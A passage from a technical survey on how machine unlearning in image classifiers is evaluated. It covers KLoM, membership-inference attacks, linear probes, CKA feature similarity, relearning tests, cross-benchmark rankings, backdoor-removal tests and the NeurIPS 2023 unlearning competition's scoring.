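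In the CIFAR-10 experiment, even the shadow models that had never trained on a particular dog image had been through unlearning for other dog images, so their outputs would be as random as those of the other models. Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding runs with poor accuracy, but the attack's score would not have revealed it.

*Attribute-to-Delete* proposes comparing unlearned models directly with retrained ones. Its measure uses the margin, which is how strongly a network favours the correct label over the others. For a given image, researchers collect the margins from many retrained models and many unlearned models, then calculate

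KLoM = *D*(margins of retrained models ‖ margins of unlearned models)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the name stands for "KL divergence of margins". A score of zero means that the two distributions are identical. If both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to

KLoM = (difference between the means)² / (2σ²)

For the unusual dog, this gives 1.2² / (2 × 0.6²) = 2. A model that guesses at random would score badly on nearly every image, because retrained models usually favour the correct label strongly.

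KLoM follows the formal (ε, δ) definition of unlearning but is easier to estimate. It measures only an average difference in one output, one image at a time, so a score near zero does not establish any particular ε and δ.

Georgiev and colleagues calculated the score from 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. On CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-9 networks and nine forget sets, of which three were random and six contained similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. They scored forgotten, retained and validation images separately, which captures damage to images outside the forget set. For each group they reported the 95th percentile, which gives more weight to badly handled images than a mean would but does not limit how bad the worst 5% can be.

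By this measure, earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, because Georgiev and colleagues searched for the best settings for each earlier method on every forget set, trying 48 combinations for SCRUB.

The paper's own method, Datamodel Matching, did much better. It predicts what a retrained model would output for each forgotten image and a sample of retained images, then trains the original model to produce those outputs. Each image has its own target, so the method is less likely to unlearn some images too much while it is still unlearning others. It also optimises directly for what KLoM measures, which favours it in this comparison.

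Setting up the predictions takes a lot of computation. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the data, but found that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. They left this training time out of their comparison of running times because one set of networks can serve many deletion requests. KLoM also needs a new group of retrained models for every forget set, which is practical for small networks on CIFAR-10 but not for large models.

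### Leakage beyond the forget set

An attacker who saved a model's outputs before a deletion can compare them with its outputs afterwards. Fu and colleagues built an attack, TC-UMIA, that uses this comparison to classify an image as forgotten, retained or never seen.

The attacker needs only the probability that the model gives to the correct label before and after unlearning. This probability should be high both times for a retained image, fall after unlearning for a forgotten image, and be lower both times for an unseen image. The attacker trains a shadow model on similar data, makes it forget some images, and uses the results to train a small neural network to recognise these three patterns. The attacker does not need to know the target model's design or unlearning method.

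On CIFAR-100, the attack was most accurate against the two exact methods, which remove the forgotten data completely. It classified 80.0% of images correctly after full retraining and 82.3% after SISA, compared with 73.6% after SCRUB and 74.9% after GA. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Comparing the model before and after unlearning reveals what changed even when the second version contains no trace of the deleted images, so the attack's success is not evidence that unlearning failed.

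Fu and colleagues also measured how many retained images an attacker could identify as training data. They ran ML-Leaks, an existing population attack, on the original model and then on the unlearned one, and compared it with TC-UMIA, which uses both models. The table gives the percentage of retained CIFAR-10 images that each attack identified against ResNet-18 models.

| Unlearning method | ML-Leaks, before | ML-Leaks, after | TC-UMIA |
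|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 80.27 | 92.87 | 96.13 |
| SISA | 72.89 | 79.52 | 84.35 |
| Sparsity (weight pruning) | 81.33 | 84.13 | 88.33 |
| SCRUB | 80.60 | 87.65 | 89.37 |
| GA | 79.13 | 88.00 | 92.40 |

Retained images were easier to identify as training data after unlearning with each of the five methods. Fu and colleagues relate this to the "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the most exposed training images exposes others.

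The largest increase, 12.6 points, came from full retraining, though the paper gives the retraining figure as 90.87 in one place and 92.87 in another. The increase is hard to explain as an effect of deletion, because the retrained model is a new network trained on almost the same data. Carlini and colleagues also found almost no change after removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Differences in training or in how the attack was calibrated for the two models seem more likely causes.

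The percentages are also an incomplete measure of leakage because they count only retained images that an attack correctly identifies as training data. An attack that labelled every image "training data" would score 100% and reveal nothing. To show that leakage increased, the table would also need the share of unseen images that the same attack wrongly identified as training data, before and after unlearning.

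Fu and colleagues tested three defences against TC-UMIA: publishing only the top label, training with differential privacy, and using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. All three weakened the attack, and dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

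## What remains inside the model after its answers change

A ResNet-18 labels an image in two stages. Most of its layers turn the image into 512 numbers, called features, and a final layer turns those into ten outputs, one for each class. Accuracy and most membership attacks use only the outputs. As with the subtraction trick, a network can therefore stop predicting "frog" while the features of frog images stay intact. Anyone who has the weights could then train a new final layer to make the network recognize frogs again.

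### How the label disappears while the features stay

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains this with neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers once they make almost no errors on their training data. All images of a class end up with features close to the class mean, and the class means, measured from their common centre, spread out as far as possible. With ten classes and means of length 1, the dot product of any two means is −1/9. The final layer has one weight vector per class, which points along that class's mean. The score for a class is the dot product of its weight vector with the image's features, so a frog image scores 1 for "frog" and −1/9 for each other class.

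Suppose unlearning raises the loss on frogs, keeps it low on the other classes, and leaves the features alone. Gao and colleagues prove that the best final layer then has these directions:

new frog weights = −(1 − γ) × frog mean

new weights for a retained class = α × that class's mean + β × frog mean

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, a frog image scores −0.8 for "frog" and 0 for every other class. A deer image still scores 0.89 for "deer" and at most 0.09 for anything else. The network never answers "frog", although the features of frog images have not changed at all.

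To test this on real networks, Gao and colleagues ran several methods on CIFAR-10, restricting changes to the final layer. Random relabelling (RL), SalUn, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all reached zero forget accuracy, with about 93% accuracy on the retained classes. That was slightly better than when the same methods could change the whole network. Fine-tuning (FT) left forget accuracy at 47.67% when applied to every weight, but lowered it to zero when restricted to the final layer.

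### Linear probes

A linear probe tests the features directly. Researchers replace the model's last layer with a new one and freeze all the others. They train the new layer on the features of all the training images, including the forgotten ones with their true labels, then count how many images of the forgotten class it labels correctly.

The table gives results, in percent, from Gao and colleagues for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class with ResNet-18. The results in the last column come from a simpler rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

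| Model | Forget accuracy | Probe, forgotten class | Nearest mean, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| Retrain | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| RL | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| FT | 47.67 | 89.71 | 89.63 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| SVD | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |

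The main objection to probes is the result in the Retrain row, where the probe recovers 77% of the forgotten class from a network that never trained on it. Features that distinguish birds from trucks also describe airplanes fairly well, and the probe is trained on thousands of labelled airplanes. A probe accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence that a model retains anything from the deleted images.

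In the table, SalUn and RL score 15 points above the retrained model, and FT and UNSIR are also clearly above it. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD score below it, so this probe gives no evidence of leftover knowledge in them, even though it recovers most of the class.

The comparison changes with the dataset. When the forget set was one CIFAR-100 class, the probe reached 85.2% on the retrained model and 75.0% on the original, and every unlearned model scored below the retrained one. When the forget set was 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, the retrained model scored 30.4%, while all the unlearned models scored between 54% and 64%, close to the original's 66.1%. The Tiny ImageNet result is the study's strongest evidence that unlearning leaves class information in the features, and it comes from a harder task than CIFAR-10.

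The retrained model's value also depends on how researchers train the networks and the probe, so a probe result can be interpreted only beside a retrained model from the same experiment. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, report 45.14% for a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against the 77.35% above. They trained their probe for ten epochs, tested it on the forgotten training images, and started their networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-10 experiments from 2025, the value averaged 65.4% over five configurations. Changing only the final layer in those experiments brought forget accuracy to zero but left the probe at 92.9%, the same as before unlearning. A method that worked on the features directly reached 66.4%, almost matching retraining.

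Studies use that comparison differently. Gao and colleagues report the retrained model's probe accuracy but treat lower accuracy as better, even when it falls below the retrained model's. Yong and colleagues use retrained models as the target. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), which studies models trained jointly by several parties, argues that absolute probe accuracy is insufficient because visual features naturally separate classes, and reports an excess score instead. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) combines a probe with a measure of similarity to the original model. This measure shows how much unlearning changed each layer, but not whether retraining would have changed it the same way.

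### Similarity of features

Two networks can hold the same information in different units, so comparing their features number by number is meaningless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing relations between images. Let *X* and *Y* hold two networks' features for the same images, one row per image, with each column's average subtracted. The table *XX*ᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of images in the first network, and *YY*ᵀ does the same for the second. Then

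CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries in *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ) / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ × ‖*YY*ᵀ‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that both networks find the same images alike, up to an overall scale, and a value near 0 means that their patterns are unrelated.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) used CKA to compare nine methods on ImageNet, with 100 of its 1,000 classes as the forget set. All nine unlearned models were more similar to the original than to the retrained model. Gradient ascent (GA), RL and SalUn badly damaged the features. On photographs from another dataset, Office-Home, the models produced by these three methods had a CKA below 0.1 with the retrained model, and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier using their features fell from 80% to between 30% and 44%.

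Other methods barely changed the features. Pseudo-labelling, which relabels each forgotten image with the retained class that the original model scored highest, produced a model with a CKA of 0.916 with the retrained model, compared with 0.898 for the original model. When Kim and colleagues repeated the unlearning but updated only the final layer, several methods produced features and accuracy scores similar to those of their full versions. They conclude that these methods mainly alter the last layer.

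Part of this pattern is unsurprising, because an unlearned model starts from the original model's weights, while the retrained model starts from scratch. Kim and colleagues gave the retrained model a CKA of 1, its similarity to itself. A second retrained network would score lower, but they did not report by how much. They made the test harder by deleting the ImageNet classes most similar to the photographs used for comparison. As the number of deleted classes rose from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling's accuracy-based score barely changed, but its feature-based score fell.

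Yong and colleagues provide the missing baseline by retraining ten CIFAR-10 models without airplanes and measuring how much the models differed from each other. They checked an eleventh as a control. The table shows average CKA with the ten retrained models and probe accuracy in percent. "Amnesiac" is based on the work of Graves and colleagues. The two versions of POUR target the features.

| Model | CKA, forgotten images | CKA, retained images | Probe, forgotten images |
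|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.20 |
| Retrain | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.14 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.02 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.68 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.24 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.38 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.24 |

Pairs of retrained models had a CKA between about 0.78 and 0.84 on forgotten images. The control was within this range, but every unlearned model was well below it, even though all five methods in the table had a forget accuracy of 0.02% or less.

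However, a low CKA does not always mean that the network retains information about airplanes. SCRUB and Amnesiac are further from the retrained models than the untouched baseline is, so they moved the features the wrong way or too far. Yet SCRUB's probe accuracy is almost identical to that of the retrained models. POUR-P has nearly the highest CKA of the unlearned models but the highest probe accuracy. The two measures detect different departures from retraining, and only the probe directly tests whether someone could recover the class.

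Yong and colleagues also compared the directions in which unlearning and retraining moved the average features. On the forgotten airplane images, SCRUB's shift had a cosine similarity of 0.925 with the shift that retraining caused, close to the control's 0.956. On retained images from the other nine classes, the similarity was −0.280, against 0.543 for the control, which means SCRUB moved those features in a direction partly opposite to retraining.

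Matching outputs do not guarantee matching features. In a final layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs, at least 502 independent input directions have no effect on the outputs, so features can move along any of them without changing an answer. Some differences in features therefore have no effect on anything the current network does.

These measures are much better suited to forgetting whole classes than to forgetting random subsets. Kim and colleagues note that removing a single image is unlikely to shift the overall pattern of features enough for CKA to detect.

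### Relearning the forgotten images

Relearning time is the number of epochs of further training that a model needs to regain what it was meant to forget. In the experiment that removed half the airplane images, Hsu and colleagues kept training each model until its loss on the forgotten images was within 5% of the original model's. The retrained model needed 17.3 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7. NegGrad+ had one of the smallest average gaps on the usual measures, but needed only one epoch. GA also needed only one, although it had mislabelled 61% of the removed airplanes before relearning. SCRUB had not recovered after 30 epochs, so it also differed from the retrained model.

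Yong and colleagues trained each model on five forgotten airplane photographs until it recognised 90% of new airplanes. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in two of its three runs and failed in the third. SCRUB took four or five, but its accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 0%. Relearning time should be reported with accuracy on the other classes, because a network that has lost all of them has not usefully relearned airplanes. Even the successful retrained models kept only 36% to 58% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 79% to 83% for SSD.

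An attacker may not need any images. The audit in *Source-Free Class Relearning* works from the unlearned network alone:

1. Draw random feature vectors and let the final layer label them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors with the highest confidence under their assigned label.
3. Take the vectors with the lowest confidence, which lie near the boundaries between classes, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
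4. Train only the final layer on both groups, then test it on real images.

The table gives average results in percent over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. DELETE is the method from *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*.

| Model | Forgotten class, before | Forgotten class, after | Retained classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0.00 | 32.72 | 92.42 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.13 | 96.24 | 88.15 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 95.19 | 90.82 |
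| SalUn | 8.41 | 80.92 | 89.56 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.18 | 91.05 |
| FT | 0.00 | 31.98 | 93.26 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.01 | 23.07 | 86.32 |

This method recovers a third of a class from the retrained model, which never saw that class, so SCRUB's 33% is not a sign of failure, but DELETE's 95% is. DELETE trains the network towards chosen output probabilities, which probably does little to rearrange the features.

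The paper condenses each result into a relearning score:

relearning score = 2 × *R* × *F* / (*R* + *F*)

*F* is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and *R* is one minus any loss on the retained classes. The averages in the table give scores of about 0.96 for DELETE and 0.49 for the retrained model. The paper subtracts the retrained model's score for the same class, which answers the objection about generally useful features. But its main results report only the largest excess among the ten classes. This makes the forgotten class look more recoverable from FT than from the retrained model, by 0.18, although on average FT regained slightly less accuracy on that class than the retrained model did.

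### Slightly altered copies of forgotten images

Hsu and colleagues look for traces that appear only when an image changes a little. An unlearned and a retrained model may give the same answer for a forgotten photograph but different answers for noisy copies of it. For each forgotten image, they define residual knowledge as

*r* = P(unlearned model labels a noisy copy correctly) / P(retrained model labels a noisy copy correctly)

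The ratio *r* divides the unlearned model's probability of correctly classifying a noisy copy of an image by the retrained model's. Each probability is estimated from 100 copies with random noise. If the unlearned model gets 60 right and the retrained model 40, then *r* = 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still recognises noisy copies of an image it should have forgotten. The score for a forget set is the average of *r* over its images.

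On CIFAR-10, with half the airplanes removed, FT and CF-k kept values about as high as the original model's. The values for GA and SSD were below 1 even without noise because these methods had forgotten too much. With noise of size about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images still showed residual knowledge.

Hsu and colleagues also argue that some disagreement is unavoidable. In a space with many dimensions, even a small region has a large boundary, so a slight change to an image can easily move it into a region where two models disagree. Their proof assumes that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

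However, the study compares the retrained model only with itself, so the 7% has no baseline, and some of it may be ordinary variation between networks. An average of ratios is also sensitive to hard images. If the retrained model gets one copy of an image right and the unlearned model gets 50, the ratio for that image is 50, and it adds as much to the average as 50 images on which the models match.

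Their remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the original model to minimise

(average loss on retained images) − λ × (average loss on altered copies of forgotten images)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Ideally, the altered copies are ones that the model still labels correctly, but random copies take less computation. RURK kept *r* near 1 for very small noise and pushed it lower for larger noise. It had the smallest average gap from retraining on CIFAR-10, 2.65 points, although NegGrad+ was almost level at 2.71.

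RURK still forgets somewhat too much. It mislabelled 14.6% of the removed airplanes, compared with 9.5% for the retrained model, and had not relearned them after 30 epochs. Its objective has no constraint to keep *r* from falling below 1, because such a constraint would require the retrained model.

### Methods that aim at the features

Gao and colleagues propose tying each class's final weights to the mean of its features, so that a method cannot turn the frog weights away from frog features. On CIFAR-10, this lowered SalUn's probe accuracy on the forgotten class from 92.6% to 84.7% and UNSIR's from 85.3% to 31.2%. SalUn and RL were still above the retrained model's 77.35%, although the paper describes the new versions as consistently below it. UNSIR was far below it. The change also undid much of the forgetting in the model's own answers, since SalUn now labelled 78% of the forgotten class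 correctly without a probe.

*POUR* (2025) starts from the same geometry and treats forgetting a class as removing its direction from the features. Yong and colleagues tested two versions. POUR-P only projects the final features, while POUR-D also trains the network. Both came closer to the retrained models on CKA than the older methods did, but neither reached the range for forgotten images. The probe recovered 83% of those images after POUR-P and 70% after POUR-D.

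In the idealised geometry, removing the frog direction moves every frog image to the centre of the other nine class means, which may explain why projection alone fails the probe. Because the frog images all sit at one point, a new final layer can still easily pick them out by giving "frog" a fixed score of, say, 0.5. Images at the centre score 0 for every other class, whereas retained images score close to 1 for their own.

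*Erase at the Core*, by Lee and colleagues, introduces EC, a method that works on several layers at once. EC attaches small modules to intermediate layers, pulls the features of forgotten images towards those of retained images, and trains each module to keep classifying the retained images. The information difference index estimates how much information about the forgotten labels remains in the later layers, with 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original. The absolute value of EC's index was 0.051 on ImageNet and 0.291 on CIFAR-100, where it was still the lowest of the ten methods tested.

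EC reduced CKA similarity to the original model far more than retraining did. On images of the forgotten ImageNet classes, the retrained model had a CKA of 0.862 with the original, while EC had 0.387. Lee and colleagues count lower similarity as better and include it in a combined score, on which EC ranks first with 85.75. By the same formula, the retrained model would score about 57, below SalUn's 59.63, even though SalUn labelled only 36% of the test images from retained classes correctly. The combined score is therefore a poor measure of how closely EC matches retraining. Lee and colleagues did not test EC on CIFAR-10.

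## Whether the ranking of methods holds across datasets, seeds and evaluations

The ranking of methods changes with the dataset, network or task, even within a single paper. The table compares fine-tuning (FT), gradient ascent (GA) and influence unlearning (IU) in experiments by Jia and colleagues. The UA columns give each method's distance from the retrained model's unlearning accuracy, in percentage points. The other columns give the average gap over all four measures. The paper prints average gaps only for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, so the rest are calculated from its published scores.

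| Forget set, dataset and network | FT, UA | GA, UA | IU, UA | FT, average | GA, average | IU, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.47 | 6.92 | 12.18 | 25.78 | 7.12 | 5.41 |
| One class, CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 72.00 | 22.49 | 11.42 | 27.73 | 13.08 | 6.82 |
| One class, SVHN, ResNet-18 | 88.52 | 16.13 | 4.89 | 25.67 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.42 | 2.13 | 3.38 | 2.74 | 4.26 | 4.07 |
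| Random 10%, CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 6.27 | 1.98 | 6.11 | 4.38 | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Random 10%, SVHN, ResNet-18 | 2.61 | 3.90 | 1.41 | 3.23 | 4.57 | 3.75 |

When ResNet-18 was made to unlearn a whole class, GA came closer than IU to the target UA on CIFAR-10 (93.08 against 87.82), but IU came closer on SVHN (95.11 against 83.87). IU also came closer on CIFAR-10 when VGG-16 replaced ResNet-18. On random subsets, each of the three methods ranked first once.

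The CIFAR-10 difference between GA and IU is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The SVHN result is harder to judge. IU's UA on SVHN has a standard deviation of only 0.02 points, or one to three images depending on the digit, so the ten trials probably all used the same forget digit and the same original model. The result may not hold for the other nine digits.

IU's first place on random SVHN images is also misleading. The unlearned model labelled 96.52% of the forgotten images and 96.30% of the retained ones correctly, so it got close to the target UA by losing accuracy on both sets.

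The average gap includes that damage and gives a more stable order. From best to worst, the methods rank IU, GA, FT in all three whole-class rows and FT, IU, GA in all three random-subset rows. The CIFAR-100 scores follow the same two orders. Some margins are tiny, such as the 0.19 points between IU and GA on random CIFAR-10 images. Even so, the task matters more than the dataset here, because FT is the best of the three on random subsets and by far the worst on whole classes.

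A method's score also depends on the network. When forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, FT reached a UA of 9% with a Swin transformer, 23% with ResNet-18, 50% with ResNet-50 and 83% with a small 20-layer ResNet. Jia and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each dataset and network, so differences in settings may explain part of this range.

### Eighteen methods with equal tuning

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison that can show whether any method does well almost everywhere. It tested 18 methods on random forget sets of 10%, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and UTKFace (faces in five age groups). The models were ResNet-18, trained on all five datasets, and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, trained on all but UTKFace, which makes nine combinations of model and dataset. In each combination, every method got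 300 tuning attempts and then ran on the same ten original models, which had different initial weights.

Cadet and colleagues scored the methods in two ways. Retention deviation measures how far accuracy is from the retrained model's:

retention deviation = |forget ratio − 1| + |retain ratio − 1| + |test ratio − 1|

Each ratio is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the retrained model's, so a perfect match scores 0. Indiscernibility uses a population membership attack:

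indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × (attack accuracy) − 1|

It equals 1 when the attack does no better than guessing. For each score, a clustering algorithm sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups. The table shows how many times each selected method reached the best group.

| Method | Best group, retention deviation (of 9) | Best group, indiscernibility (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients (MSG) | 8 | 9 |
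| FT | 8 | 6 |
| Convolution Transpose (CT) | 7 | 9 |
| SalUn | 6 | 6 |
| Random relabelling (RL) | 5 | 6 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 | 5 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 5 |
| IU | 1 | 0 |
| GA | 0 | 0 |
| Fisher forgetting (FF) | 0 | 0 |

MSG compares the slopes of the loss on the forget and retain sets, resets the weights where the combined slope is smallest, and then trains on the retain set. CT transposes the convolutional weights and then trains on the retain set. Both methods come from a 2023 unlearning competition and also resisted U-LiRA, the stronger per-example attack. FF failed to produce ten usable models in any combination.

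Some methods did poorly in individual settings, which these counts don't show. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, MSG's test accuracy was 38%, against 55% for retraining. Its retention deviation was 0.71, not far below the original model's 0.85, while FT scored 0.05. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CT scored 0.14, barely better than the original model's 0.16.

Of the nine combinations, those with MNIST are less informative because the original model's retention deviation is only 0.01 with either network, which leaves unlearning methods almost nothing to improve. Some methods' performance also depends on the type of network. SCRUB was in the best group for retention deviation in three of the five ResNet-18 combinations but only one of the four with TinyViT.

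Cadet and colleagues fixed the data split in their main comparison, so the ten seeds changed the initial weights but not the forget set. The ranking therefore comes from a single draw of images per dataset, and another draw could change the order of methods with similar scores.

Repeating the attack across seeds also revealed a problem with it. On CIFAR-100, it identified about 10% of the forgotten images as forgotten in all ten retrained ResNet-18 models, although none of those models had trained on them. Random guessing would identify only 0.1% of them every time. The attack is probably detecting how easy these images are to classify, so a method may have forgotten an image even if the attack always identifies it.

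### How a weak baseline flatters new methods

According to Cadet and colleagues, most new methods had been compared only with FT, GA and RL. GA is a particularly poor baseline because in all eight of the nine combinations where it produced usable models, its retention deviation was worse than that of the untouched original model. On UTKFace, GA had a retention deviation of 1.34, compared with 0.35 for the original model.

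GA usually made membership harder to detect than in the original model, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. A new method can therefore beat GA on accuracy without forgetting anything. GA's main advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it ran 91 times as fast as retraining, compared with 8 times for FT.

Cadet and colleagues recommend replacing GA with NegGrad+, which also trains on the retain set. Their results suggest that well-tuned FT should be in every comparison too, since few of the more complicated methods beat it consistently.

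### The same methods on three kinds of forget set

Cadet and colleagues tested only random forget sets. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 21 approximate and two exact methods in six scenarios, each with a different forget set: part of one class, a random subset, a whole class, images with very low loss, images with very high loss, and poisoned images. Its 11 metrics are accuracy on the three sets, five versions of a membership attack, distance between weights, running time and storage.

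The table shows forget and test accuracy, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three of the scenarios. The forget accuracies are calculated from the differences from the retrained model that the paper reports. PGU is based on gradient projection. The test set includes airplanes in every scenario, so the target test accuracy drops to 84.15% when the model has to forget all airplanes.

| Model | Forget, 1,000 random | Test | Forget, 1,000 airplanes | Test | Forget, all 5,000 airplanes | Test |
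|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 90.10 | 92.93 | 93.40 | 93.03 | 0.00 | 84.15 |
| SCRUB | 100.00 | 93.26 | 100.00 | 92.85 | 0.00 | 83.58 |
| SalUn | 98.60 | 92.64 | 100.00 | 93.13 | 3.48 | 84.33 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 52.00 | 50.14 | 0.00 | 82.37 | 0.00 | 83.81 |
| PGU | 94.70 | 92.81 | 91.80 | 91.48 | 85.14 | 90.67 |
| l1-sparse | 100.00 | 92.75 | 100.00 | 92.66 | 97.00 | 91.78 |

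SSD matches retraining almost perfectly when the forget set is every airplane. When the forget set is only 1,000 airplanes, a fifth of the class, SSD still erases the whole class, and on a random subset it ruins the network. SCRUB also does well on the whole class, but in the other two scenarios its model still labels every forgotten image correctly. PGU comes closest to retraining when the forget set is the 1,000 airplanes, but when it is the whole class, PGU's model still recognises 85% of the forgotten images.

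MUBox's l1-sparse result contradicts an earlier one. Jia and colleagues reported a UA of 100 when the method forgot one CIFAR-10 class with ResNet-18. In MUBox, with the same dataset and network, its forget accuracy was 97%, which is a UA of 3, even though Li and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper. They tested only the airplane class and report no spread across runs, but a difference of 97 points is too large to be ordinary noise.

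Missing details may cause some of these disagreements. Li and colleagues examined 49 papers from 2019 to 2024 on unlearning in image classifiers and found code for 28 of them, but only 12 of the 28 came with full instructions for setting it up and running it.

A ranking can also depend on which output the membership attack uses. After SalUn was used to forget the 1,000 airplane images, an attack based on whether the predicted label was correct classified none of them as absent from the training data, while an attack based on confidence classified 99.30% as absent. The retrained model's values were 6.60% and 13.70%, so SalUn seems to forget too little when judged by the first attack and far too much when judged by the second.

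Li and colleagues don't always judge methods by how close they come to the retrained model. On the low-loss images, they consider SSD and MSG the best compromises, although both methods left forget accuracy at least 15 points below the retrained model's, which by that standard means they forgot too much.

### Removing poisoned images

The MUBox poisoning tests check whether each method can remove the effect of poisoned training images, a purpose that the usual benchmark leaves out. In one attack, Li and colleagues swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane and truck, for 2,500 or 5,000 images. In a backdoor attack, they added a small patch to 5,000 images and labelled them all "airplane". The tests assume that the model's owner already knows which images were poisoned.

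With 2,500 swapped labels, SCRUB and SalUn were among the most effective methods. The l1-sparse model recovered its test accuracy but still predicted the false labels for many of the poisoned images. With 5,000 swapped labels, l1-sparse gave the best balance between accuracy and removal.

The ranking of methods changed again with the backdoor. Most methods removed it and kept accuracy on clean images high, but several from the 2023 competition did not. The competition's winner, Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (FCS), had been among the best methods with 2,500 swapped labels, but it left the backdoor working on about 35% of test images. The rate for the retrained model was about 10%, because a tenth of the test images really are airplanes. Success against swapped labels is therefore weak evidence that a method will remove a backdoor.

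### How the NeurIPS competition scored forgetting

The competition took place at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, from September to November 2023. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 1,200 teams, although its detailed count is 1,121. The task was to make a ResNet-18, trained to predict age groups from photographs, forget certain people. Participants submitted code without access to the photographs or the trained models. The code had to process 512 models within eight hours, or about 56 seconds each.

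The score estimates ε in the formal definition of unlearning. For one forgotten image, the organisers collect the output for the correct label from many unlearned and many retrained models. An attack then classifies each output as coming from an unlearned or a retrained model. Let *a* be the share of unlearned models it misclassifies as retrained, and *b* the share of retrained models it misclassifies as unlearned.

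Let *B* be the set of models that the attack calls "retrained". A retrained model is in *B* with probability 1 − *b*, and an unlearned model with probability *a*. The definition requires

1 − *b* ≤ e^ε × *a* + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ log[(1 − δ − *b*) / *a*]

Swapping *a* and *b* gives a second lower bound. The organisers try many attacks, some with one cut-off and some with two, and keep the largest ε for each image. If δ is negligible and the best attack has both error rates at 30%, ε is at least log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If both rates are 10%, ε is at least about 2.2.

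Each image then earns points according to its ε, and the points halve with every step of 0.5. An image with ε = 2.2 earns a sixteenth as much as one below 0.5. The average over the forget set is the forgetting score *F*, and

final score = *F* × (retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy)

This evaluation is closer to the formal definition than comparing average accuracies, because it compares distributions of outputs for each image. It still covers only one output on the forgotten images, and a better attack could find a larger ε. A model also gets a higher final score for being more accurate than the retrained one, which the average gap would count as an error.

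### What stayed stable in the competition

Triantafillou and colleagues later recalculated *F* in several ways to see whether a smaller evaluation would give the same ranking. The most thorough version repeats the experiment 20 times, each time with 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained ones. Another version uses less compute by training those models once and reusing them in every repetition. A third draws repeated samples from a fixed pool of models. The relative order of the leading methods was similar in all of these. It also held when the number of models changed and in a check for attacks that fitted chance patterns in the sample.

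The exception was the version that needs the least computation, which starts every unlearning run from a single original model. It gave FCS too low a score, probably because FCS adds no random noise of its own. The competition used this version, with 512 runs, because computing time was limited.

This stability is compatible with the reversals between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because the recalculations all estimated the same quantity and used the same photographs, network, task and method settings. They show that researchers can rank methods with far fewer models, but not that the ranking holds when those conditions change.

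Changing the metric or the dataset altered the results. Several methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy had very different *F* scores. Triantafillou and colleagues also tried the methods on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, first with the settings from the face data and then with settings chosen by a small search over 27 combinations. Some of the top competition methods still beat the older ones, but others did not, and several fell behind RL.

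The fourth-place method, which prunes 99% of the weights, was by far the best on FEMNIST without new tuning. On the face data it had the highest *F*, but it also lost the most from the final score's adjustment for accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues caution that participants had developed their methods to improve this score, while the older methods may have been designed for other goals.

Four competition methods appear in both later benchmarks, which allows a direct comparison. RNI repeatedly adds noise to the weights while training on the retain set. The MUBox columns give differences from the retrained model, in percentage points, for 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images.

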